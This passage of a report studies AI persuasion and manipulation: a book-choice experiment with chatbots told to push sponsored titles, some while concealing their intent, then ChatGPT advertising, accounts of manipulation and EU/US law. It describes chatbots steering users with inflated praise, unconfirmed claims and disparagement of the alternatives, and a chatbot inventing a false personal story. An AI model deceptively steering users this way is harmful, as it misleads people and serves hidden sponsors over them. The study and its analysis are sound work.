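The experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes much closer to shopping. In January and February 2026, they recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but because of a logistical problem the researchers later paid them its price in cash instead.

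A computer randomly chose one in five of the books it showed each person and marked them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, so someone choosing without influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

The researchers compared five ways of presenting the books. Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which suggested five books at a time. In the first chatbot version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used its original description. In the second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in the fourth they instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and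 Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% | about −5 points |
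| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% | about −5 points |

*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Detection accuracy is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for people who noticed no promotion.*

The paper's headline comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, is between groups that used different interfaces. Comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of the instruction to persuade, which was 34 percentage points, so about one person in three chose a sponsored book because of what the chatbot wrote about it. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference.

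Labels did little to protect people. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The labelled version also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single round. More than half the people still chose a sponsored book after the researchers told them the chatbot would promote some.

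Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still did much better than listing sponsored books first. Only 14.6% of people who used this version noticed any promotion, compared with 22.3% for the chatbot that persuaded openly but without labels. Most of those who did notice could say which books it had favoured.

### A book or a dollar

The researchers then offered everyone a choice between the book and a $1 bonus. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they did not want, more should have taken the dollar. But the share who kept the book ranged only from about 30% to 39% across the five versions, and the differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

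Another possible explanation is that few people wanted their book very much. Around two-thirds gave up a book worth about $7 for $1, and people who hardly care which book they get are easy to steer. The test also came right after the sales talk, which may have made people value the book more. Researchers would have to ask them again after they had read the book to find out whether they had chosen well.

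Persuasion moved demand from one book to another without increasing total demand. The promoted book's publisher would gain at other publishers' expense. The shop would sell about as many books as before, though it could charge the publisher for the promotion.

Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let people change their minds. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They learned little new about the sponsorship, so they may have been reacting to the description of the experiment as a study of manipulation. Others may have regretted their choice but stuck with it to seem consistent.

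The book was free, and the researchers had asked participants not to look up titles elsewhere, which probably made persuasion easier than it is in a real shop. But a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to enjoy them, while this chatbot had to promote whatever book the computer had picked, which made persuasion harder.

### How much of the persuasion was storytelling

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven persuasion strategies and had three language models check every book description for them. The table shows the most common strategies in the conversations with the openly persuading chatbot.

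| Strategy | Where it was more common | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored books | 96 |
| Saying why the book suits this reader | Sponsored books | 65 |
| Plausible claims that the catalogue could not confirm | Sponsored books | 43 |
| Pointing to the book's popularity | Sponsored books | 33 |
| Warnings and caveats | Other books | 55 |
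| Flat, minimal description | Other books | 42 |

The chatbots mostly steered people by giving the sponsored book about 67 more words than the others and by finding fault with the alternatives. They rarely made plainly false claims in favour of sponsored books. The chatbot that hid its intent did less of this steering and almost never gave the other books flat descriptions, which may be why it persuaded fewer people.

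None of the eleven strategies is storytelling. The closest is explaining why a book suits the reader, which the researchers define partly as "constructing a narrative of special fit". But a chatbot that recommends a thriller because someone enjoyed two others is giving a reason rather than recounting what happens to characters. The experiment therefore cannot show how much stories contributed.

The study does allow a rough upper estimate for personalisation, the strategy closest to storytelling. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a sponsored book was 11.8 points more likely to be chosen if the chatbot used personalisation for all the sponsored books and none of the others. The actual difference in use was 65 points, which gives about 8 points (0.65 × 11.8). Even if all the personalisation counted as storytelling, it would explain less than a quarter of the 34-point effect. By the same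 calculation, warnings and flat descriptions of the other books add up to about 19 points. These figures rest on correlations, because the chatbots chose their own strategies. The researchers could also learn little about the effect of praise, because the chatbots used it for nearly every sponsored book.

Stories could also have come from the products themselves. Many of the books were presumably novels, which are hard to recommend without describing some of the plot. The longer descriptions of sponsored novels may have included more of it. A chatbot selling torches or phones would have to get a story from elsewhere.

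Descriptions of sponsored books were more confident and slightly less analytical than those of other books. In the British political experiments, by contrast, chatbots that gave more facts changed more minds. Someone choosing a novel may care more about whether it sounds enjoyable than about evidence.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Commercial messages are now a regular part of chatbots. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, although Sam Altman had once called advertising a last resort. By late October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

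OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. That was less than a dollar a year per weekly user. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's ad system uses the conversation to decide which ad to show. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what a person wants from several messages, and that advertisers then compete in an auction. A person who has asked about walking home in the dark might see an ad for a torch. OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that ads do not influence those answers, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

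If that is right, these ads are more like the labelled placements in ordinary search than the persuading chatbot. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first in a chat had only a small effect, and an ad outside the answer may have less. The 61.2% figure indicates what could happen if a company let advertisers shape the answers themselves. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to check whether this was happening without access to a system's instructions and records.

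Retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, are closer to the experiment's set-up, because the company that runs the assistant also sells the goods. The experiment does not show that either assistant steers shoppers towards particular products.

The newest ads come closer to storytelling. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced ads with pictures. OpenAI planned to test them first while people wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the pictures are meant to help people imagine how a product could fit into their lives. Escalas studied this kind of imagined use, though viewers who see only a single picture have to supply the story themselves.

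It is hard to tell how much these ads increase sales. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* gives early results from companies that measure advertising. In one, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer credited to a ChatGPT ad than for one credited to search ads. But a person can click on an ad for something they were already going to buy. OpenAI is exploring tests that compare sales in different regions, which would help show how many purchases the ads caused.

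### How buying differs from voting

Selling differs most clearly from political campaigning in that shoppers come looking for advice. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research products, while political campaigns struggle to get voters to reply to a chatbot at all. A shopping assistant also gives its advice while the customer is choosing, so the effect needs to last only until the customer pays. In the British political experiments, by contrast, more than half of the effect had gone within a month. In the fundraising experiment where AI outdid professional canvassers, people also donated on the spot.

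Shoppers may also have weaker preferences than voters. Most people in the book experiment were choosing among titles they could give up for a dollar, while many voters have supported the same party for years. But the experiment tested only books, and someone who has bought the same brand of phone for a decade may be as hard to persuade as a loyal voter.

Influencing a small number of people is more valuable to a seller than to a campaign, because a shop profits from every extra torch it sells, but 500 extra votes are worth little to a campaign that loses by 10,000. Shoppers may also be more careful than voters, since they have to live with what they buy, while a single vote almost never decides an election. No experiment has directly compared AI's influence on shoppers and voters. The 34-point effect on book choices and the 21-point effect on a hypothetical referendum are not comparable,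 because the tasks, chatbots and people were different.

Shoppers have a protection that voters lack, because they can reverse many of their purchases. The debriefing results give limited support for this. Some people gave up their book after the researchers told them about the promotion, but most who had kept it still wanted it. Without labels, fewer than a quarter of the people who used a persuading chatbot noticed any promotion, and shoppers who neither notice the promotion nor are told about it have no reason to reconsider.

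## When persuasion by story becomes manipulation

A story can change someone's mind without wronging them. A novel may turn a reader against the death penalty, and few people would call that manipulation. Calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism, but philosophers disagree about what the criticism is. Most contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people good reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Many stories also fall between the two, because they force nobody and rarely contain explicit reasons.

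### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes two problems with the common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Taken literally, the definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, since their targets do think about what to do. If it covers every influence that isn't an argument, it includes a graphic film about texting while driving, which most people would consider fair. The philosopher Massimo Renzo therefore argues that manipulators exploit people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, by leading them to respond badly to the reasons they have.

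*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. The manipulator can adjust three "levers": beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what people think they have reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things only as far as they are relevant. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, to make her anxious and therefore easier to bully. What he says is true but irrelevant to their decision.

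In Noggle's account, the relevant ideal is the one the influencer believes in, much as lying depends on what the speaker believes. A racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear is therefore not manipulating anyone, though Noggle says this may be worse than manipulation. In a 2025 book, he broadened the account to cover any influence that works by getting people to make a mistake, including acting against their better judgement.

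Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh the pressure like any other consideration, so a decision to give in is still that person's own.

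In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies that manipulation often happens in plain sight. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who knows exactly why she sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk also finds it odd that a salesman's trick should stop being manipulation because the customer is alert enough to see through it.

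Klenk instead proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something and do not care whether their method shows that person any reason for it. He first called this indifference "carelessness", but changed the word because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it made manipulators sound lazy when many of them plan cleverly. In the bus campaign, the staff were manipulating readers if they would still have told Rosa's story even if it had given them no reason to want a late bus. Much ordinary selling also counts as manipulation by this standard, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

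*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines manipulation specifically for AI systems. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage their decision-making. It does not require intent, so a reviewer can apply it to a conversation without knowing what anyone was trying to do.

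El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Honest advice can have a harmful outcome, as when someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. But a trick that gets someone to eat well still harms their ability to decide for themselves.

### Is every persuasive story manipulative?

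The argument that persuasion by story is manipulation starts from the theory that people absorbed in a story think of fewer objections. If that is how stories persuade, they succeed partly because readers judge them less carefully than they would an argument.

Readers also adopt beliefs from stories they know are fiction, which is hard to explain if they are weighing evidence. So if a campaign uses Rosa's story instead of the figures because readers will argue with the story less, it seems to be trying to avoid their judgement, even if every word is true.

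This argument relies on absorption more than the evidence supports, because absorption seems to explain little of the advantage stories have over other messages. Stories also don't need to hide their purpose to meet less resistance.

Even when people raise fewer objections to a story, that alone doesn't show that the story bypassed their judgement. A clear mathematical proof also draws few objections, because it answers them. Readers of Rosa's story may object less because it contains little to dispute. To find out, researchers would have to check whether absorbed readers miss objections they would otherwise consider good, such as that one walk home doesn't show how many people need the bus.

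Noggle thinks some influences that are not arguments are acceptable. For example, someone might describe the suffering of starving children in vivid detail so that a listener feels sad enough to give it the importance it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and thinks it often does no wrong, because it moves the listener's emotions towards what the speaker believes is the right response.

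A similar defence is that stories supply evidence about what a situation is like. The leaflet with the figures does not convey what it is like to walk along an unlit road in November with vans passing close by. Voters who always drive may give that experience too little weight, and a story could correct that. If their objections came from not knowing what the walk is like, dropping them would be an improvement. But the story helps only if it describes the experience accurately.

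Walter Fisher, the communication scholar who held that people treat stories as reasons, went further and objected to the idea that public reasoning consists of formal argument. Most people have no training in formal argument, so they would have to leave decisions to experts. In his narrative paradigm, people are storytellers by nature and judge stories by a different kind of rationality. They ask whether a story is coherent, which includes whether its characters behave consistently, and whether it fits what they know from their own lives. A resident who has walked the river road can notice a false detail in Rosa's story without any training in logic. If Fisher is right, stories appeal to a kind of judgement that everyone can use.

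Fisher's two tests work better against clumsy stories than against skilful lies. A careful liar keeps the details consistent, and a prejudiced reader may find that a prejudiced story fits their experience. Coherence and fit are even weaker signs of truth in an AI-written story than in a neighbour's account, because language models can easily write coherent stories, and a model with information about the reader can also match them to that reader's life.

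These replies leave little reason to think that all stories manipulate, though some may. Context matters too. Many philosophers would say that a playwright who plays on an audience's emotions does nothing wrong, and one plausible reason is that people go to the theatre wanting this. The same people may not have agreed to let a campaign play on those emotions to win their votes.

### Five cases compared

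The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases:

- **Novel:** A supporter of public transport publishes a novel, sold as fiction, about a town that falls apart after losing its buses.
- **Anecdote:** The campaign prints a resident's true account of a van that nearly hit her, knowing that nothing similar has happened in ten years.
- **Known fear:** A chatbot knows that a resident is afraid of being followed at night, so it tells a story in which a man follows Rosa home.
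- **Invented narrator:** An account in the name of Rosa, who does not exist, describes her walk as a real event.
- **Hidden sponsor:** A shopping assistant recommends a torch by telling a story about a walker who felt safer with it. It does not mention that the manufacturer pays for recommendations.

The table shows a likely verdict on each, with "bypassing reason" read literally. "Leading astray" is Noggle's 1996 account, "indifference" is Klenk's, and "exploiting bias" is short for El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

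| Case | Bypassing reason | Leading astray | Hidden influence | Indifference | Exploiting bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | No | No, if the author believes in its outlook | No, if the outlook is plain | Only if the author doesn't care whether it shows readers reasons | Probably not |
| Anecdote | No | Yes, if the campaign wants people to think it typical | Yes, if readers could not easily find out | Yes, if the campaign chose it only because it works | Yes |
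| Known fear | No | Yes, if the operator thinks the fear is excessive | Yes, if the resident doesn't know about the tailoring | Yes, if the operator chose the fear only because it works | Yes, if the story exaggerates the danger |
| Invented narrator | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Hidden sponsor | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Taken literally, the idea of bypassing reason applies to none of these cases. People who believe the invented Rosa is real reason that the road is dangerous because a resident says so, which would be sensible if she existed. Renzo's version fits this case much better, because the campaign relies on readers reasoning well from a false premise.

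Whether the anecdote is manipulative depends on whether we judge the campaign or the text. According to Noggle, a volunteer who honestly believes that near misses happen every week is not manipulating anyone, but readers still get a false picture of the road. El-Sayed and colleagues judge the text and how it works. Their list of techniques to watch for includes leaving out relevant facts and treating isolated incidents as trends to make people afraid. Their approach is more practical for a regulator or a platform, which cannot easily check what the volunteer believed, but it is less suitable for deciding whom to blame.

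The accounts disagree most about the story of the man who follows Rosa. A woman who walks home alone at night may have good reason to be afraid, and the story could show her a real benefit of the late bus. El-Sayed and colleagues consider personalisation low-risk for this reason. Someone worried about their carbon footprint, for example, loses nothing if an argument for taking the train focuses on emissions. But El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalisation can make a manipulative technique work better, and that fearmongering may work especially well on anxious people.

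If the chatbot says openly, "I chose this story because you told me you were afraid of being followed," the influence is no longer hidden, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have much less reason to object. Klenk could still call it manipulation, as he does with the ads that Zaire fully understands. A disclosure rule would therefore solve the problem on the first account but not on Klenk's.

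The accounts come closest to agreeing about the invented narrator, but there is an awkward exception. A campaigner might interview ten late-shift workers and invent Rosa to convey what they told her. If she kept Rosa only because the story showed readers real reasons for a late-night bus, she is not indifferent to reasons. On a strict reading of Klenk's definition, she has deceived her readers without manipulating them. Either his definition is too narrow here, or deception is a different wrong that we should judge separately. She could avoid the problem by labelling Rosa as a composite of real workers.

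The torch recommendation may well be good, but the hidden payment still matters because a customer who knew about it would trust the story less. Noggle also counts such omissions as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its income goes on large salaries.

### What changes when the storyteller is a machine

A campaign writer who invents Rosa has to decide to lie, and colleagues may object, whereas a chatbot can invent a different Rosa in each of a million conversations, most of which no person will review. El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as one reason for caution. They also point out that a chatbot can adapt to how someone responds, and that long contact lets it influence people in steps too small to notice. Covert persuasion of this kind had little effect on opinions in the eight-week field experiment, but a company that tries it still treats its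 users badly.

AI also makes it easy to choose a message purely for its effect. In the large British experiments, some chatbots sent whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive, regardless of whether it gave the person a good reason. This closely resembles the indifference Klenk describes. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly writes that for manipulators "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one".

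In those experiments, though, the most persuasive chatbots tended to be the ones that gave the most facts. A system designed only to persuade may therefore often send people relevant information. El-Sayed and colleagues would count a true and relevant fact as rational persuasion, however the system chose it. Klenk would look at why the system chose it, and could call the same sentence manipulation. His view has the clear advantage of explaining why we should worry about such a system even while it behaves well, since it would send a false story instead if that worked better.

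A language model also has no life experience to draw on. It can describe a frightening walk convincingly because many people have written about such walks in its training text. Its description may be accurate, just as a novelist who has done the research can write well about a job they never had. So an AI-written story labelled as fiction can still give readers some idea of what a situation is like, although no one who was there has checked it. But if a chatbot claims to have made the walk itself, that claim is false. El-Sayed and colleagues see a related risk whenever a chatbot builds rapport, because it may seem to have feelings or a bond with the user that, in their view, it cannot have.

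The hardest question is whether a system without intentions can manipulate at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that win more votes for a candidate. It may end up using tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers have suggested several ways to describe this:

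- Manipulation doesn't require an intention, so the algorithm manipulates people.
- Manipulation does require an intention, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone.
- The algorithm manipulates people only in a looser sense, or does something similar to manipulation.
- The algorithm manipulates people if it works without any concern for whether they see reasons.
- The algorithm's influence is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent this.

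On Noggle's 1996 account, only the people behind the system could be manipulators, because only they can intend to lead anyone astray. Suppose an operator tells a chatbot only to be as persuasive as possible, and the chatbot invents a mother who waited nine hours in an emergency room. The operator did not ask for the lie and may never learn of it, so on Noggle's account no one is a manipulator here. Marcia Baron's view covers many such cases. She argues that a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get them to do what the person wants while being reckless about how. An operator who gives such an instruction and never checks the results fits that description. The Zurich researchers are an easier case, because their planned instructions explicitly allowed invented personas.

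Klenk once suspected that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. He wrote that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason for an action. Today's chatbots can explain reasons and answer objections to them, so his argument now looks much weaker. But a system can explain reasons without aiming to help anyone see them, and it is hard to tell from a conversation whether the system has that aim.

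We may be able to decide who is responsible without settling what the system itself is doing. The operator chose the goal, usually benefits from the result and could have tested what the chatbot says. The model's developer shares some responsibility if it trained the model to change opinions without checking how the model does so. Neither can excuse itself by saying that the machine meant no harm, because a reader who believed in Rosa has a false belief either way.

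Developers can't solve the problem just by telling a model not to manipulate. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about making AI systems act as people intend, describes the line between guiding people and manipulating them as an unsolved problem. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest giving a model a list of manipulative techniques and asking it to detect them in conversations, but warn that people can get around detectors built on instructions and a few examples. Such a detector would also struggle with an invented narrator like Rosa, because nothing in her post shows that she does not exist.

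### Four possible signs of manipulation

Falsehood is an unreliable sign of manipulation, though it is the easiest to look for. The campaign's anecdote and Jack's remark about layoffs are both manipulative, yet both are true. False stories can also be innocent. Most sentences in a novel are false, and nobody minds because readers know they are reading fiction. Someone who passes on a false story in good faith is mistaken but hasn't manipulated anyone.

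Concealment explains why the invented narrator and the hidden sponsor seem unfair, but not what is wrong with an open guilt trip. Nor does it explain what is wrong in another case Klenk discusses, where a man openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that he can beat her to a promotion. Some unnoticed influence is also harmless. Readers rarely notice how a novelist builds suspense, and don't feel cheated when they find out. Hiding a fact seems to matter when knowing it would have changed how far readers trusted the story. By that standard, it matters that Rosa doesn't exist, but not how her paragraphs are ordered.

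Exploiting a vulnerability is a sign of manipulation, but it is hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability, because every persuader appeals to something the listener cares about. A fear of walking home in the dark may be a weakness to exploit, or an accurate sense of danger that should inform the decision. To tell which, we need to know how dangerous the road is, and people on opposite sides of the bus vote may disagree about that. The sign is more useful when the weakness has nothing to do with the choice. For example, a chatbot that learns someone is lonely and uses this to sell them a torch is hard to defend, however dangerous the road is.

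A fourth test is to tell people how they were influenced and ask whether they still endorse their choice. This test is appealing because people apply their own standards rather than a philosopher's. In the experiment where chatbots promoted books, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the researchers explained the promotion. Taken at face value, this means they accepted how the chatbot had influenced them.

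But people's later approval may itself result from the influence, since a story can keep affecting people after they learn it was false. Someone who says "I would have wanted the late bus anyway" may be right, or may no longer remember how little they cared before. People can also approve of an outcome and still object to the method. For example, a woman whose friend tricked her into not going back to an abusive partner may later be grateful, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her. Conversely, people may give up a good choice because they are angry about how someone influenced it.

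Asking people in advance avoids some of these problems, because the influence has not yet changed what they think. In the book experiment, most people who had a warning and labels from the start still chose a promoted book. Their choices do not show whether they were content to let the chatbot influence them or objected but were unable to resist. Researchers could learn more by also asking people, before the conversation begins, whether they want the chatbot to try to persuade them.

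## What laws and company rules forbid

The EU and the United States both forbid shops to sell goods with testimonials from customers who don't exist, but neither bans persuasive stories in general. The rules are much weaker for political campaigns that use testimonials from invented voters, and in the United States the Constitution limits how far lawmakers can tighten them.

### The EU ban on manipulation

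Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans certain manipulation outright. It covers anyone who supplies an AI system or uses one professionally, if the system meets four conditions:

- **Technique:** It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted behaviour:** Its aim or effect is to materially distort what people do.
- **Impaired decision:** It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
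- **Significant harm:** The result causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* recommend reading the ban narrowly. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but regulators will probably start from them.

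Presenting the invented Rosa's walk home as real would probably meet the first condition. The European Commission counts false or misleading information as a deceptive technique if it is meant to deceive people, or does deceive them, in a way that undermines their free choice. A chatbot that has learned in training that made-up experiences persuade people could therefore qualify even if nobody intended the deception. One that occasionally gets a fact wrong usually would not. A novel sold as fiction would probably not meet the condition either, because it deceives nobody.

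The second condition requires a substantial influence on behaviour. Regulators only have to prove that the technique was likely to have this effect or that someone used it for this purpose, not that anyone acted differently. They would normally consider the likely effect on an average member of the target group, but if a chatbot had tailored Rosa's story to one resident's fears, they could consider the effect on that resident instead.

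For the third condition, the European Commission expects an informed person to know the relevant facts, the options and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Readers who mistake Rosa for a witness lack one of those facts. A true story might also meet the condition, because the EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead in how it is presented. But the Commission accepts that persuasion can lawfully appeal to emotion, provided people know what the system is for and receive accurate information.

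Most persuasive stories would not meet the ban's last condition, which is significant harm. The main harms that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects, but the effect on each person must still be significant. A shop that used a story about an invented craftsman to take €30 from each of 100,000 buyers would collect €3 million and might still not violate the ban. A chatbot whose invented recovery story persuaded a patient to stop taking essential medicine would be much more likely to violate it.

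It is unclear whether a changed vote could count as significant harm under the EU AI Act. The European Commission mentions wider harms to society and lists democracy among the values the Act protects, but it gives no example in which the only harm is that deceived people voted differently. A changed vote on a late bus that costs each household $15 a year would be a weak case for significant harm.

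Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. If a chatbot exploited a customer's loneliness to sell a torch, regulators would have to use the general ban, which also requires significant harm, and the price of a torch is unlikely to qualify.

### Telling people that AI is involved

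The AI Act's disclosure duties are easier to apply because they don't depend on whether anyone is harmed. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month. But people must already be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

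Companies must design chatbots so that people know from the first exchange that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission (2026) applies this duty to social media bots in its guidelines, and does not accept a notice buried in the terms and conditions as enough. AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. A bot that posts as Rosa and answers her neighbours would break these rules. But if a campaign worker copies an AI-written post onto the message board, readers are not interacting with an AI system, so this particular duty does not apply.

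A second duty covers deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. The law's definition refers to "existing persons", but the European Commission includes people who could plausibly exist. An AI-made photograph of Henry the bootmaker at his bench would therefore need a label, as would a video of a synthetic influencer testing a real product. A film that is obviously fiction can disclose the use of AI more discreetly, so the notice does not spoil it.

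The labelling duty is narrower for text. AI-written text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics. Fantasy novels and most advertising copy are exempt, though advertising copy may need a label if it makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. Text also needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires this review to include at least a fact-check, which for Rosa's testimony should include checking whether she exists.

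Even a correct label leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the person in the story exists. "Written with AI" could mean that a real laundry worker asked a chatbot to tidy up her account, or that a campaign made her up. Readers tend to be less persuaded by stories labelled as AI-written, but this would affect the real worker's story as well as the invented one. Labelling a deceptive story also does not make it lawful, since other laws still apply. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that the EU duties require transparency but do not restrict what people can use AI for.

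### Political ads and sales in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires political ads to be labelled and to show who paid for them, which election or referendum they concern, and whether the sponsor targeted particular people. Online targeting with personal data requires explicit consent, and sponsors may not profile people by sensitive data such as their political opinions. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than apply these rules.

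The regulation does not require anyone to judge whether an ad is true. A campaign could pay for an ad narrated by an invented Rosa, label it correctly and comply. Readers would know who had paid for the story but not that she was made up.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it requires no significant harm. It also lists practices that are always unfair, including posting fake consumer reviews or endorsements and falsely claiming to be about to close down. A shop in the EU that told Henry's farewell story could break the rule on false closing claims even if Henry were real.

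On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the substance of the existing rules and ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could itself investigate some widespread violations and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal, most businesses would have a year to comply.

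The new ban might apply to a sales chatbot that invents experiences, but the proposal has gaps. The Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but the proposal's article on personalised ads contains no such ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The article forbids profiling-based ads only if they use sensitive data or the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor. It might not cover an ad that used a customer's fear of walking home, gathered from an ordinary chat about torches. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the ideas but leave open whether the proposal would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

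### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has had a rule against fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. A business may not create or knowingly buy a testimonial that misrepresents whether the customer exists, used the product or had the experience described. This includes testimonials written by AI. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule governs businesses, so it doesn't apply to a political campaign that publishes a testimonial from an invented voter.

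By 2025, more than half of U.S. states had passed laws on AI in election messages. Most target realistic images, audio or video that falsely show a candidate doing or saying something. Some ban such material shortly before an election, and others require a disclaimer. A written story about an invented laundry worker would usually fall outside these laws because it doesn't impersonate a candidate.

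Broader laws can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving the Medal of Honor. Four justices wrote that a false statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, though the government can punish lies told to obtain money. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content, which had been challenged by a man who made a parody video of Kamala Harris.

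Requiring every storyteller to give a real name would also be difficult. In 1995, the Supreme Court upheld the right of Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman, to hand out anonymous leaflets opposing a school tax. A law against invented witnesses could easily cover anonymous authors too, even though the two are different. Courts have been more willing to accept rules that require the sponsors of election ads to identify themselves.

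### What the AI companies forbid

A company can refuse to write a campaign's story even where the law allows it. The main developers have drawn the line in different places:

- **Anthropic** broadly banned campaign and lobbying content until September 2025. Its usage policy then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.
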